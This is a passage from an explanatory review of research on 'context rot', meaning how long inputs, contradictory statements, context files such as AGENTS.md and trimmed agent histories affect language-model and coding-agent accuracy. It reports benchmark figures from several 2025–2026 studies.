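With *d* = 10, the relevant token has a weight of about 0.96 in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 0.18 in a context of 100,000 tokens. Its weight falls because there are a hundred times as many filler tokens, even though each is as irrelevant as before.

In the 1,000-token input, replacing one filler with a token that scores as high as the relevant one lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to about 0.49. The added token draws as much attention as about 22,000 fillers.

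The effect of length therefore depends on *d*. With *d* = 15, the relevant token keeps a weight of 0.97 even among 100,000 tokens, but a second token with the same score would still cut that weight by about half. A model that is very good at telling relevant text from irrelevant text could lose little accuracy on long inputs and still have trouble when two sentences both look like the answer.

This example simplifies a single step. A real model repeats the step in many layers, each with many "heads" that score the tokens differently, and real fillers don't all have the same score. A weight of 0.18 doesn't mean an 18% chance of a right answer, because the relevant token may still stand out clearly from all the others.

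### Early tests with hidden facts

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which reported that models used a fact less reliably when it was near the middle of a long input than when it was at the beginning or end.

Two years later, Chroma, a company that works on search tools for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Its report, *Context Rot* (2025), used a common test called needle in a haystack, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask about it. In one version, they asked what the best writing advice from a college classmate was, and the hidden sentence gave the answer, to write every week. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the hidden sentence. Chroma tried the hidden sentence in 11 positions and found no notable difference between them, so the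 problem with information in the middle of a text doesn't appear in every test.

Some versions also contained distractors, such as a sentence about the best tip from a college *professor*, which was to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. The 2025 results therefore already showed both causes in the formula. Chroma attributed the decline without distractors to length, because the question and answer stayed the same. But a longer text also contains more sentences that might resemble the answer.

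### How steep the decline was in 2026

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 tokens, 16,000, and so on up to a million. The tasks included finding one passage among similar ones, tracing connections in a network, answering questions about code and learning a classification from examples.

From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the input doubled. On that pattern, adding 8,000 tokens to an input of 8,000 lowers the score about as much as adding 64,000 to an input of 64,000, so each added token does more harm when the input is short.

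Above 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash continued to decline gradually, losing between 5 and 15 points by a million tokens. Other models declined sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.4 to 54.4 when the input doubled to 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 to 7.0.

Some of these sharp drops in accuracy occurred partly because the test software cut out the middle of inputs that were too long for a model's context window, so the model never received the text it needed. This isn't context rot, though it matters to anyone who wants to use the model on inputs of that length.

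Each model also has a combined score for the range up to 128,000 tokens and another for the range up to a million. The million-token score was 24.3% lower on average. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5%, and largest for GLM-4.7, at 60.5%. These figures understate the decline somewhat, because both scores include a third component from tests whose length didn't change.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally held up better. Eleven of the 15 lost less than 25%, while the losses of the 11 other models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues present this as a correlation only, and their own scores give a reason for caution. They ran three models both with and without reasoning:

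| Model | Reasoning | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | on | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | off | 63.1 | 50.6 | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | on | 64.3 | 47.1 | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | off | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32.4% |
| GLM-5 | on | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31.2% |
| GLM-5 | off | 49.5 | 37.3 | 24.6% |

Reasoning raised every score, but two of the three models lost a larger share of their score with reasoning than without it as inputs grew longer. The difference between the groups is therefore probably due largely to which models were in them. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran with reasoning, while the group without reasoning included several smaller or older models.

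The decline also depended heavily on the task, so a single figure for a model's context rot would hide large differences. When the range grew to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, and its score for answering questions from documents fell from 74.9 to 30.5, but its score for learning from examples was still 98.0. Code scores held up comparatively well for many models.

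### Answers about things that don't exist

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a narrower but very large test, using 172 billion tokens. A program filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

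When inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved from 24.8% to 28.6%, but Roig attributes this to noise because the model did so badly at both lengths.

Only 11 of the models could also take 200,000 tokens. Four of them show how differently models can behave:

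| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.7 lost the fewest points of any model up to 128,000 tokens but lost 26 points beyond that length, a drop that could not have been predicted from the first two columns. GLM 4.6 gave made-up answers to 7% of the questions about nonexistent things at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. Made-up answers are worse for an agent than an honest "not found," since the agent may act on them.

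Roig tested only models with openly available weights, using his own test framework, which nobody else has yet used to replicate these results. He also chose the best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) for each model and input length. Users who don't know the best setting would probably see somewhat lower accuracy.

Neither of these large tests shows why accuracy falls, because the tasks also get harder as the inputs get longer. In Roig's test, a longer input contains more documents, so it is harder to count or add up facts across all of them. In *ATLAS*, the network to trace gets bigger and more passages resemble the right one. People would also do worse on the longer versions. To find the cause, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only what surrounds it.

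### The case that length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could usually solve and inserted filler between the facts and the question. Their main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The problems were questions from standard tests of school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and a simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50.

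The researchers first checked that the models could still find the facts. When filler from Paul Graham's essays brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama repeated the facts and the question word for word on 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, about as often as it did without filler. Yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The models recited the text in a separate run, however, so their ability to copy it doesn't prove that they made full use of it when solving the problems.

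The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem was "Let x1=100, and x2=x1. If x3=x2+46, then what is x3?" Without the spaces, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 was 100 but a few lines later gave no answer, saying it did "not have the value of x2." With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy on the task of adding variables fell by 48 points. Another version put the spaces first and the facts directly before the question, so that only the total length changed. Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20 points and Mistral's by up to 17.

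In the last version, masking prevented the model from attending to any filler, including spaces, but the filler still took up positions in the input. This left only the facts and the question, up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on adding variables and from 62.8% to 41.7% on general knowledge. Mistral lost between 8 and 34 points, depending on the task.

This result is hard to explain with the attention formula, because masked tokens drop out of the sum entirely and so shouldn't lower accuracy. If length caused the loss, it did so through some effect that the formula leaves out.

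Larger models lost much less accuracy from the blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, about 3 on programming and 1 on general knowledge, and nothing on adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost less than 4 on any other task. The published figures for Claude are unreliable, because two tasks have identical rows and the table and the text name different versions of the model.

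Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copied out the relevant facts, then solved the problem in a new, short input containing only that copy. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, the remedy raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a different test. These gains don't show whether length or distracting text had lowered accuracy, because the remedy removes both.

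### The case against competing statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the content of the added text causes accuracy losses that are blamed on length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences of the same form about 51 different nouns. Both versions were the same length and had the right sentence in the same position.

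The five models were very small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of them answered at least 97% of the questions correctly up to about 4,000 tokens, and the fifth got 91% at 2,000. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which Liu also tested on longer texts, got at least 96% at 32,000 tokens. When sentences about other codes replaced the neutral filler, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

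Contradictions caused most of the drop in accuracy. The program chose the nouns at random, so some of the added sentences gave a second code for the river. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models got 97% to 100% right when the text had no contradiction and 25% to 52% when it had at least one. For Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2,000 tokens, one contradiction typically cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of what it had been in a short text. Six or more cut it to about 3%.

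However, the low accuracy at 32,000 tokens doesn't show that the model overlooked anything, because the average text of that length contained about 50 contradictory codes for the same noun. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in the experiment indicates which is right, so even a careful person could only guess.

Sentences that only looked similar, giving the code of a mountain or a bridge, lowered accuracy very little. They test distraction better than contradictions do, because the question still has one right answer. But Liu could measure their effect only in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, because every text of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction. Chroma's distractors also left the question with one right answer, but they did lower accuracy in long texts. They were harder to rule out than the code of a mountain because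 they were about the same subject as the right answer and differed from it by a detail.

Liu also measured how much attention the models gave to the right sentence, averaged over the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Over 126,473 trials, this measure explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, depending on the model, while text length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the losses barely rose until the average weight fell to about 0.35, and below that they rose steeply. This fits the idea that sentences compete for a fixed amount of attention, but doesn't prove it, because Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers changed too. In texts without contradictions, the measure explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

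### Why a masked token is a poor test of length

Liu repeated the masking experiment on general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B and got a similar result. Accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, so the effect isn't limited to the models that Du and colleagues chose.

But masking also lowered accuracy on a task where visible filler did not. On the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 96% to 99% right when the neutral filler was visible and only 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. If length were the cause, accuracy should have been about equally low in both cases. Masking probably lowered accuracy because it leaves a huge gap in the text's positions, with one sentence at position 10 and the next at position 30,000, and such gaps never occur in training.

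Using blank spaces as filler has a similar flaw. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 59.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it got 57.5% right when the filler was ordinary neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was blank spaces. Thousands of spaces in a row are evidently strange input for a small model, which may account for much of the harm that Du and colleagues attributed to length.

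Their remaining experiment, with the essays, used normal, visible text and still found large losses at 30,000 tokens. Liu didn't test visible filler on general-knowledge questions beyond about 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt retrieval. A mathematics problem takes several steps, while looking up a code takes one, so a small loss at each step could add up. The essays may also have distracted the models, so neither side has isolated the effect of length on reasoning.

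The two explanations, length and competition, lead to different advice. For example, an agent's instruction file might say that "clean up" covers only local branches. If length reduces accuracy, twenty other true sentences in the file all make that instruction slightly harder to follow. If the problem is competition, those sentences do almost no harm, and the dangerous one is a line somebody wrote last year telling the agent to delete merged branches on the server too. Shortening the file would then help only if it removed that line.

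Agents also create contradictions of this kind as they work. For example, an hour-old list of branches may stay in the context next to a newer one. The premature answers in Laban and Hayashi's conversations may have competed with the later facts in the same way. Unlike the codes for the river, such contradictions often have a right answer, but the agent has to work out that, for instance, the newer list is the valid one.

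### From small models to frontier models

These effect sizes don't apply to the most capable models. The 80 points that a model with 1.5 billion parameters loses to contradictory sentences are weak evidence of how many points Claude or GPT would lose. Du and colleagues found far smaller losses in GPT-4o than in Llama 3.1 8B, and even GPT-4o is now an old model. In the formula, a more capable model presumably has a larger *d*, so irrelevant text reduces its accuracy less.

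Near-matches probably still reduce accuracy to some degree in current models, though how much is unknown. The harm follows from any attention whose weights sum to one, and Chroma observed it in models that were among the best available in 2025. The best models in *ATLAS* still got worse as inputs grew, often most sharply in retrieval and in answering questions from documents, where longer inputs contain more near-matches. The competition account predicts this pattern, but the tasks also became harder in other ways.

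Outside researchers can't mask tokens inside a proprietary model or measure its attention, but they can control the input. A useful experiment would give current models the same reasoning problems at 8,000, 128,000 and a million tokens, with ordinary unrelated text added in one version and near-matches that don't contradict the answer in another. If accuracy also fell with the unrelated text, then length itself would reduce accuracy, even in a file whose sentences are all true and consistent with each other.

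## Tests of giving models more background information

Most tests of long inputs add text that the model doesn't need. But people who write longer instructions add text they expect to help, and its benefit may outweigh any harm from the extra length. To find out, researchers compare the same model with and without the added information.

### Notes that grow

The strongest case for more context comes from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which a model accumulates written lessons from its own attempts at a kind of task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) that a context should be a detailed "playbook" rather than a summary, because a model can pick out the relevant parts itself.

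ACE has three steps. In generation, an agent attempts a task and notes which of its existing lessons helped or misled it. In reflection, the model reads the record of the attempt and works out why it succeeded or failed. In curation, the model turns those findings into short new entries for the playbook. For example, if an agent missed half of a user's files because the file service lists them one page at a time, the model might add an entry about requesting every page.

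Each playbook entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. An ordinary program adds new entries, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates, and the model never rewrites the whole playbook. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to avoid two problems with earlier methods.

They call the first problem brevity bias. Programs that improve prompts automatically tend to end up with short, general instructions. In an earlier study on generating software tests, these programs kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected," which leaves out everything specific to the project.

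The second problem is context collapse, in which a model that rewrites all its notes after every task suddenly discards most of them. In one run of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, more than six points below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes at all. This is a single case, but it shows how much useful information a poor summary can leave out.

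Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email, and on two tests of financial analysis. All the tests used DeepSeek-V3.1. Each method in the table prepared its context on training tasks before the test began. GEPA is a program that repeatedly revises a prompt after examining the agent's mistakes.

| Method | AppWorld score | Finance score |
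|---|---|---|
| No added context | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| Prompt improved by GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with the correct answers to the training tasks | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without the correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

ACE beat GEPA by a large margin on AppWorld, 13 points. It kept most of that lead without the more elaborate parts of its method. A version with no separate reflection step or repeated passes over the training tasks still scored 55.1.

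ACE can also update its playbook after each test task. It scored 59.5 on AppWorld this way when it started with a playbook from the training tasks, and 56.1 when it started with an empty one. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9, so starting with an empty playbook reduces ACE's lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

These gains don't show that length is harmless, because ACE's playbooks differ from GEPA's prompts in content as well as length. The lessons in the playbooks evidently helped more than any context rot hurt, but a shorter playbook with the same lessons might have done better still, and the comparison doesn't include one.

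Longer context also costs less than its token count suggests, because model providers charge less for input they have recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input tokens qualified for this discount, which cut input costs by 83%.

### Lessons need reliable feedback

A model can learn useful lessons only if it has a way to separate good attempts from bad ones. In AppWorld, code that fails to run is a reliable sign of a bad attempt, which may be why ACE scored only about two points lower there when it wasn't given the correct answers.

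One of the finance tests, FiNER, gives no such signal. The model has to assign each word or number in company reports to one of 139 categories, and it sees no error if it picks the wrong one. ACE raised accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers to the training tasks, but only to 71.1% when it didn't. When it updated its playbook during the test without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the score with no playbook.

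A person who rejects an agent's result and explains why provides the feedback that FiNER lacks. Without that feedback, an agent working alone may record a wrong lesson and reload it for every later task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, ACE tolerated some bad lessons and performed worse than the unaided model only when every update was deliberately harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also accept that some tasks need little context. A number puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only a single rule, and models often do better with brief, general instructions on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

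### Two studies of AGENTS.md files

A playbook from ACE covers one kind of task and comes from many attempts at it. Programmers' context files, such as AGENTS.md, have to cover every task in a project, and few people test whether they help. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file. Some developers write the file themselves, while others run a command that has the agent study the project and write it.

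Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of file in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of reported problems in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added a context file. Each agent attempted each task once, and automatic tests checked whether its code worked.

Files written by models lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks. Both changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The same files raised the average cost by 20% and 23%, both statistically significant increases.

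Files written by developers could be tested only on the new tasks, where they raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21). The percentages below show how much the agents differed.

| Agent and model | No file | File written by the model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
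| Qwen Code, Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Models scored about four points higher on average with files written by developers than with files written by models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The weakest model gained the most from a developer's file, and the strongest did slightly worse with one, but each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

The files may still have an effect even though the result isn't significant. The p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points for the developers' files, so this experiment can't rule out a gain of five points, which a team might well pay 20% more to get.

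Context rot probably doesn't explain the weak results. The developers' files averaged only 641 words, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between file length and success rate.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 124 tasks from ten repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md file and once without. With the file, the median time per task fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70. The mean number of output tokens fell by 20%, and the median by 17%.

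The two studies don't conflict over whether context files lead to better code, because Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked. They compared 50 of the agent's results with the developers' own changes, but only to check that the agent had made a real attempt. A faster finish could mean either that the file spared the agent some searching or that the agent did less testing.

The disagreement about cost is harder to resolve. Both studies used Codex with closely related models, yet in Gloaguen and colleagues' study the average cost of a task with GPT-5.2 rose from $0.38 to $0.54 when the agent had a developer's file. Part of the difference could come from what each study measured. Lulla and colleagues' study found a drop in output tokens, but users also pay for input, and the median number of input tokens rose by 3%. The mean fell by 10%, however, so the average bill would probably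 have fallen too.

The tasks and files probably matter more. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of no more than 100 lines in at most five files, and used only repositories whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its coding conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks included much larger changes, one of them nearly 2,000 lines long, and they didn't select files by content. In a small change, finding the right place in the code may be most of the work, so a good description could save much of it. Lulla and colleagues suspect that this explains their result, but they didn't examine the agent's steps. With only ten projects in one study and 12 in the other, a few unusually good or bad files could also have shifted either average.

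### Facts the agent can find for itself

Context files mix facts that an agent could find in the project, facts it couldn't find anywhere, and rules it must follow. The evidence for including each of the three differs.

A project's folder structure is typical of the information an agent can find for itself. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, eight of the 12 developer-written context files had an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files written by three of the four models. Agents given these overviews did not reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the file in its context.

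Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted all the other documentation from the projects and repeated the test without Claude Code. This time the models' files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The overviews had apparently been accurate and usable, but redundant in projects that already had other documentation. This could also explain why some programmers insist that a context file helped them, since many small projects have hardly any documentation.

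Agents can miss information that is available to them. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) reports how much of the necessary code agents find when they fix problems in real projects. Experienced developers first marked the lines someone would need to see to make each fix. On 500 difficult tasks, GPT-5 found 61% of those lines, but they made up only 30% of the lines it retrieved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective but found just 31% of the necessary lines. Agents also left relevant code they had seen out of their final work. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out nearly a fifth of it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than two-fifths.

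Agents could therefore still benefit from help with finding things, but a general overview seems too vague to provide it. Information about the specific problem might work better. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, tested this by giving agents records of earlier work on a related problem. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 300 programming tasks and saved everything it did. They then gave it 99 new tasks, each linked to one of the earlier ones, for example because one problem report mentioned the other.

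| What the agent received | New tasks solved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the earlier tasks | 26 |
| The full record of the related task | 27 |
| A summary of the related task | 34 |
| All the full records, to search as it liked | 26 |
| All the summaries, to search as it liked | 22 |

The summaries averaged 217 tokens and the full records about 25,600. Each summary was the last paragraph of the full record, so agents given the full records also had the summaries, yet they solved seven fewer tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence for keeping context short. It also supports Barba's advice to keep the reasons for decisions and throw away the transcripts.

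When the agent had to choose a summary itself, it picked the right one for only 36% of the tasks and solved fewer tasks than it had with no summaries, probably because the wrong ones misled it. Commercial tools that store and retrieve an agent's memories did somewhat better, with success rates of 24% to 30%, but none matched the 34% the agent achieved when given the correct summary.

A difference of seven or eight tasks out of 99 could partly be luck. But on a larger set of 376 tasks, the correct summary improved the results of all five models that Zhu and colleagues tried by one to five percentage points. Some of the summaries were more relevant than the notes a programmer usually has. In at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the developers had fixed the earlier problem and the new one with the same code change, so a good summary nearly gave away the answer. But Zhu and colleagues also kept summaries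 of failed attempts, which would have made the notes less useful.

### Descriptions that replace looking

Extra information can lower accuracy even when it is true, relevant and short. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required them to find answers in files, databases, documents and web pages. In some runs, the prompt described what each source contained, how to read it and how it related to the others. This description didn't contain any answers, and the prompt told the model to verify everything in it.

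The description's effect depended on how each model behaved without it. Without the description, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash often gave up, wrongly claiming that no relevant data existed. Adding it raised their accuracy by 4.6 points on average because it showed them that the data existed and where to look. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without opening any files, and the description raised their accuracy by 3 points.

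Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by far the most accurate of the seven models, almost always inspected the data when they had no description. Adding a description barely changed their average accuracy (−0.4 points), but in some runs they stopped inspecting the data altogether. In 73 runs, Opus used its tools without a description but not with one, while the reverse happened in only 11. In the runs where these three models stopped inspecting the data, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

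Sourati and colleagues examined 100 cases in which these models answered correctly without the description but incorrectly with it. The description had misled the agent in only two of them, while in 25 the agent had stopped checking. For instance, an agent might be told, correctly, that a sales table lists a price for each product. It might then answer from the price column and miss a second column with discounted prices. Without the description, it would have inspected the table and noticed the second column.

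This loss occurs because the description changes what the agent does, and the agent then misses facts that the description leaves out. Neither length nor competing statements can explain it. The prompt already told the agent to verify, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the loss. Similarly, people in Shi and colleagues' experiments corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when they saw its candidate answers.

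The description also raised the cost per task by between 14% and 86%, with the largest increases for the three strongest models. Agents made 22% to 30% fewer calls to the model, but each call was more expensive because it included the description. The tasks were questions about data, where a wrong figure from a table looks like any other. Programming agents may behave differently, because some of their wrong assumptions are exposed when the code doesn't run.

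### Facts the agent can't find

Added text helps much more when it contains information the agent has no other way of getting. Gloaguen and colleagues' study includes a good example, although they were testing something else. They had an agent rewrite the problem reports in SWE-bench Lite to state precisely what the finished code should do. With no context file in either case, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3 30B Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. No context file in the study produced gains nearly that large.

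The agent that rewrote the reports could see the developers' fix, so it may have included details a user would not have known to ask for. Gloaguen and colleagues told it not to reveal the solution, then inspected its descriptions for the 138 new tasks and found none that did. The result also fits the large gains from complete requirements in *SWE-Clar*.

Context files did little on the new tasks partly because all 138 tasks came with rewritten descriptions that already specified the required behaviour. In ordinary work, a user might type one vague sentence and rely on the context file for the rest, so the file could matter more than it did in the experiment.

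Adding more kinds of instruction doesn't reliably help an agent, even when it has no other source of information. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries using only an AGENTS.md file. The file could contain an overview, a description of the functions, details of how the code works, examples of tests, and steps for rebuilding the library. They tested all 31 combinations of these five categories with two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4.

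Gemma 4 never produced a library that passed all of the original tests, and GPT-5.4 did so about 13% of the time. The best results came from files with one, two or three categories rather than all five. GPT-5.4's files led to a fully working library in 13 of 80 attempts when they included rebuilding steps, and in 5 of 80 when they included details of how the code works.

These differences are too small to show which category is best. Polandra and colleagues tried each combination only once per library and model. A model also wrote every file separately, so two files could describe the same function in different detail, and a file meant to contain only an overview sometimes included other material. The low success rates are more informative. Whichever of the five categories a file included, it usually lacked some detail that the tests required, and adding another category doesn't help if that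 detail is still missing.

### Rules the agent has to follow

When a context file contains a rule about which of several workable methods to use, agents generally follow it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Tools specific to one project showed the same pattern. The files' weak effect on success rates therefore isn't due to agents ignoring them.

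Much of the extra cost comes from the work of following instructions. With a context file, agents ran more tests, read more files and searched more. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the instructions about testing from the models' files and ran GPT-5.2 on the new tasks again. The cost fell by 21%, while the success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference well within chance. The testing instructions therefore added cost without a detectable gain in the success rate. However, that rate only measures whether the code passed a fixed set of tests, which covered 75% of the changed lines on average. It wouldn't reflect any faults that the agent's own tests caught in the remaining lines.

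Success rates also don't measure the value of rules that don't affect whether the code works. A team may want every change to use the same package manager or follow a naming convention because people have to maintain the code afterwards, but an agent that ignores both can still pass every test. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out files written by models for now, and limiting those written by people to requirements that the project's existing documentation doesn't cover.

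The sentence telling an agent that "clean up" covers only local branches would pass that test, because it is both a rule and a fact the agent can't find. A list of the project's folders would not, at least in a project with decent documentation. But a sentence in a context file only makes the right action more likely, and a single lapse is enough to delete a colleague's branch. The figures for uv show that agents take up a recommended tool, but they don't measure how often agents break a prohibition. For a command that must never run, a permission rule in the harness is safer, since the harness applies it however the model interprets its context.

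## Tests of trimming an agent's history as it works

A context file takes up a fixed amount of space, but an agent's work keeps adding to its context. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 150 tokens of reasoning and commands and 850 tokens of tool results. After 100 steps, its context holds 105,000 tokens. Because the model receives the whole context at every step, it has processed about 5.45 million tokens of input by then. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples that total.

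These proportions are realistic. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that tool results made up more than 85% of the text in their search agents' contexts. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through sessions of just over 100 user requests without trimming, and the contexts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens.

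### What each method discards

A harness can shorten the history in several ways, which lose different things.

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Observation masking | Its reasoning, its commands and the latest tool results | The content of older tool results |
| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest messages | Everything the summary omits, and the exact wording of the rest |
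| Notes in files | Whatever it wrote down, once it opens the file again | Whatever it didn't think to record |
| Fresh start with a written plan | The plan | The rest of the conversation, including failed attempts |

Masking is the easiest to reverse. If the harness masks an old list of branches, the agent can still see which command produced it and run that command again. Compaction is harder to reverse because the agent may not know that anything is missing. A fresh start can lose the most, but it gives a person a convenient moment to read and correct the plan before the next session begins.

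Products combine these methods. According to Busch and colleagues, Claude Code first clears older tool results, then summarises the history when the window is nearly full. When Codex compacts the history, it keeps the user's most recent messages, up to a limit. The coding tools Amp and Cline can start a new session from a summary the model wrote, but Busch and colleagues found no measurements of the benefits or drawbacks of doing this. Most experiments have tested masking and compaction.

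### The same task in larger surroundings

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how agents perform on the same task when they have more material to read. In one of its 15 tasks, an agent collects the dates of final exams from a university's course website and from emails, then puts them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails, so the researchers could lengthen the material from 8,000 tokens to 256,000 without changing the user's request. They created five versions of each task at each of seven lengths.

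Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at 8,000 tokens, 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 completed 72.0%, 38.7% and 21.3% at the same lengths. At the longest settings, some models exceeded their context windows, and the harness then cut the oldest text. But GPT-5.2's score fell by 51 percentage points even though its 400,000-token window was larger than any of the generated material.

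The work may also get harder as the material grows, as in *ATLAS* and Roig's test. An agent that handles each exam correctly 98% of the time would get a spreadsheet of ten exams entirely right 82% of the time, but one of 100 exams only 13% of the time.

The agents made more tool calls as the material grew, up to about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the number of calls levelled off for most models. Models that retrieved more text tended to complete more tasks.

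Managing the context better raised accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash at 128,000 tokens. One promising method lets the agent write a program that calls the tools. The program can read 400 emails and return only the exam dates, so the rest of the text never enters the context. Both models are several generations old, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do.

### Agents that give up early

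In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how lengthy searches end. They tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax-M2.5) on three sets of questions that can take dozens of searches to answer. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

As runs got longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they said they couldn't confirm, long before their context windows were full. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three sets, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Such endings were also common among a model's failures on questions it answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, so the agents often abandoned questions they could have answered.

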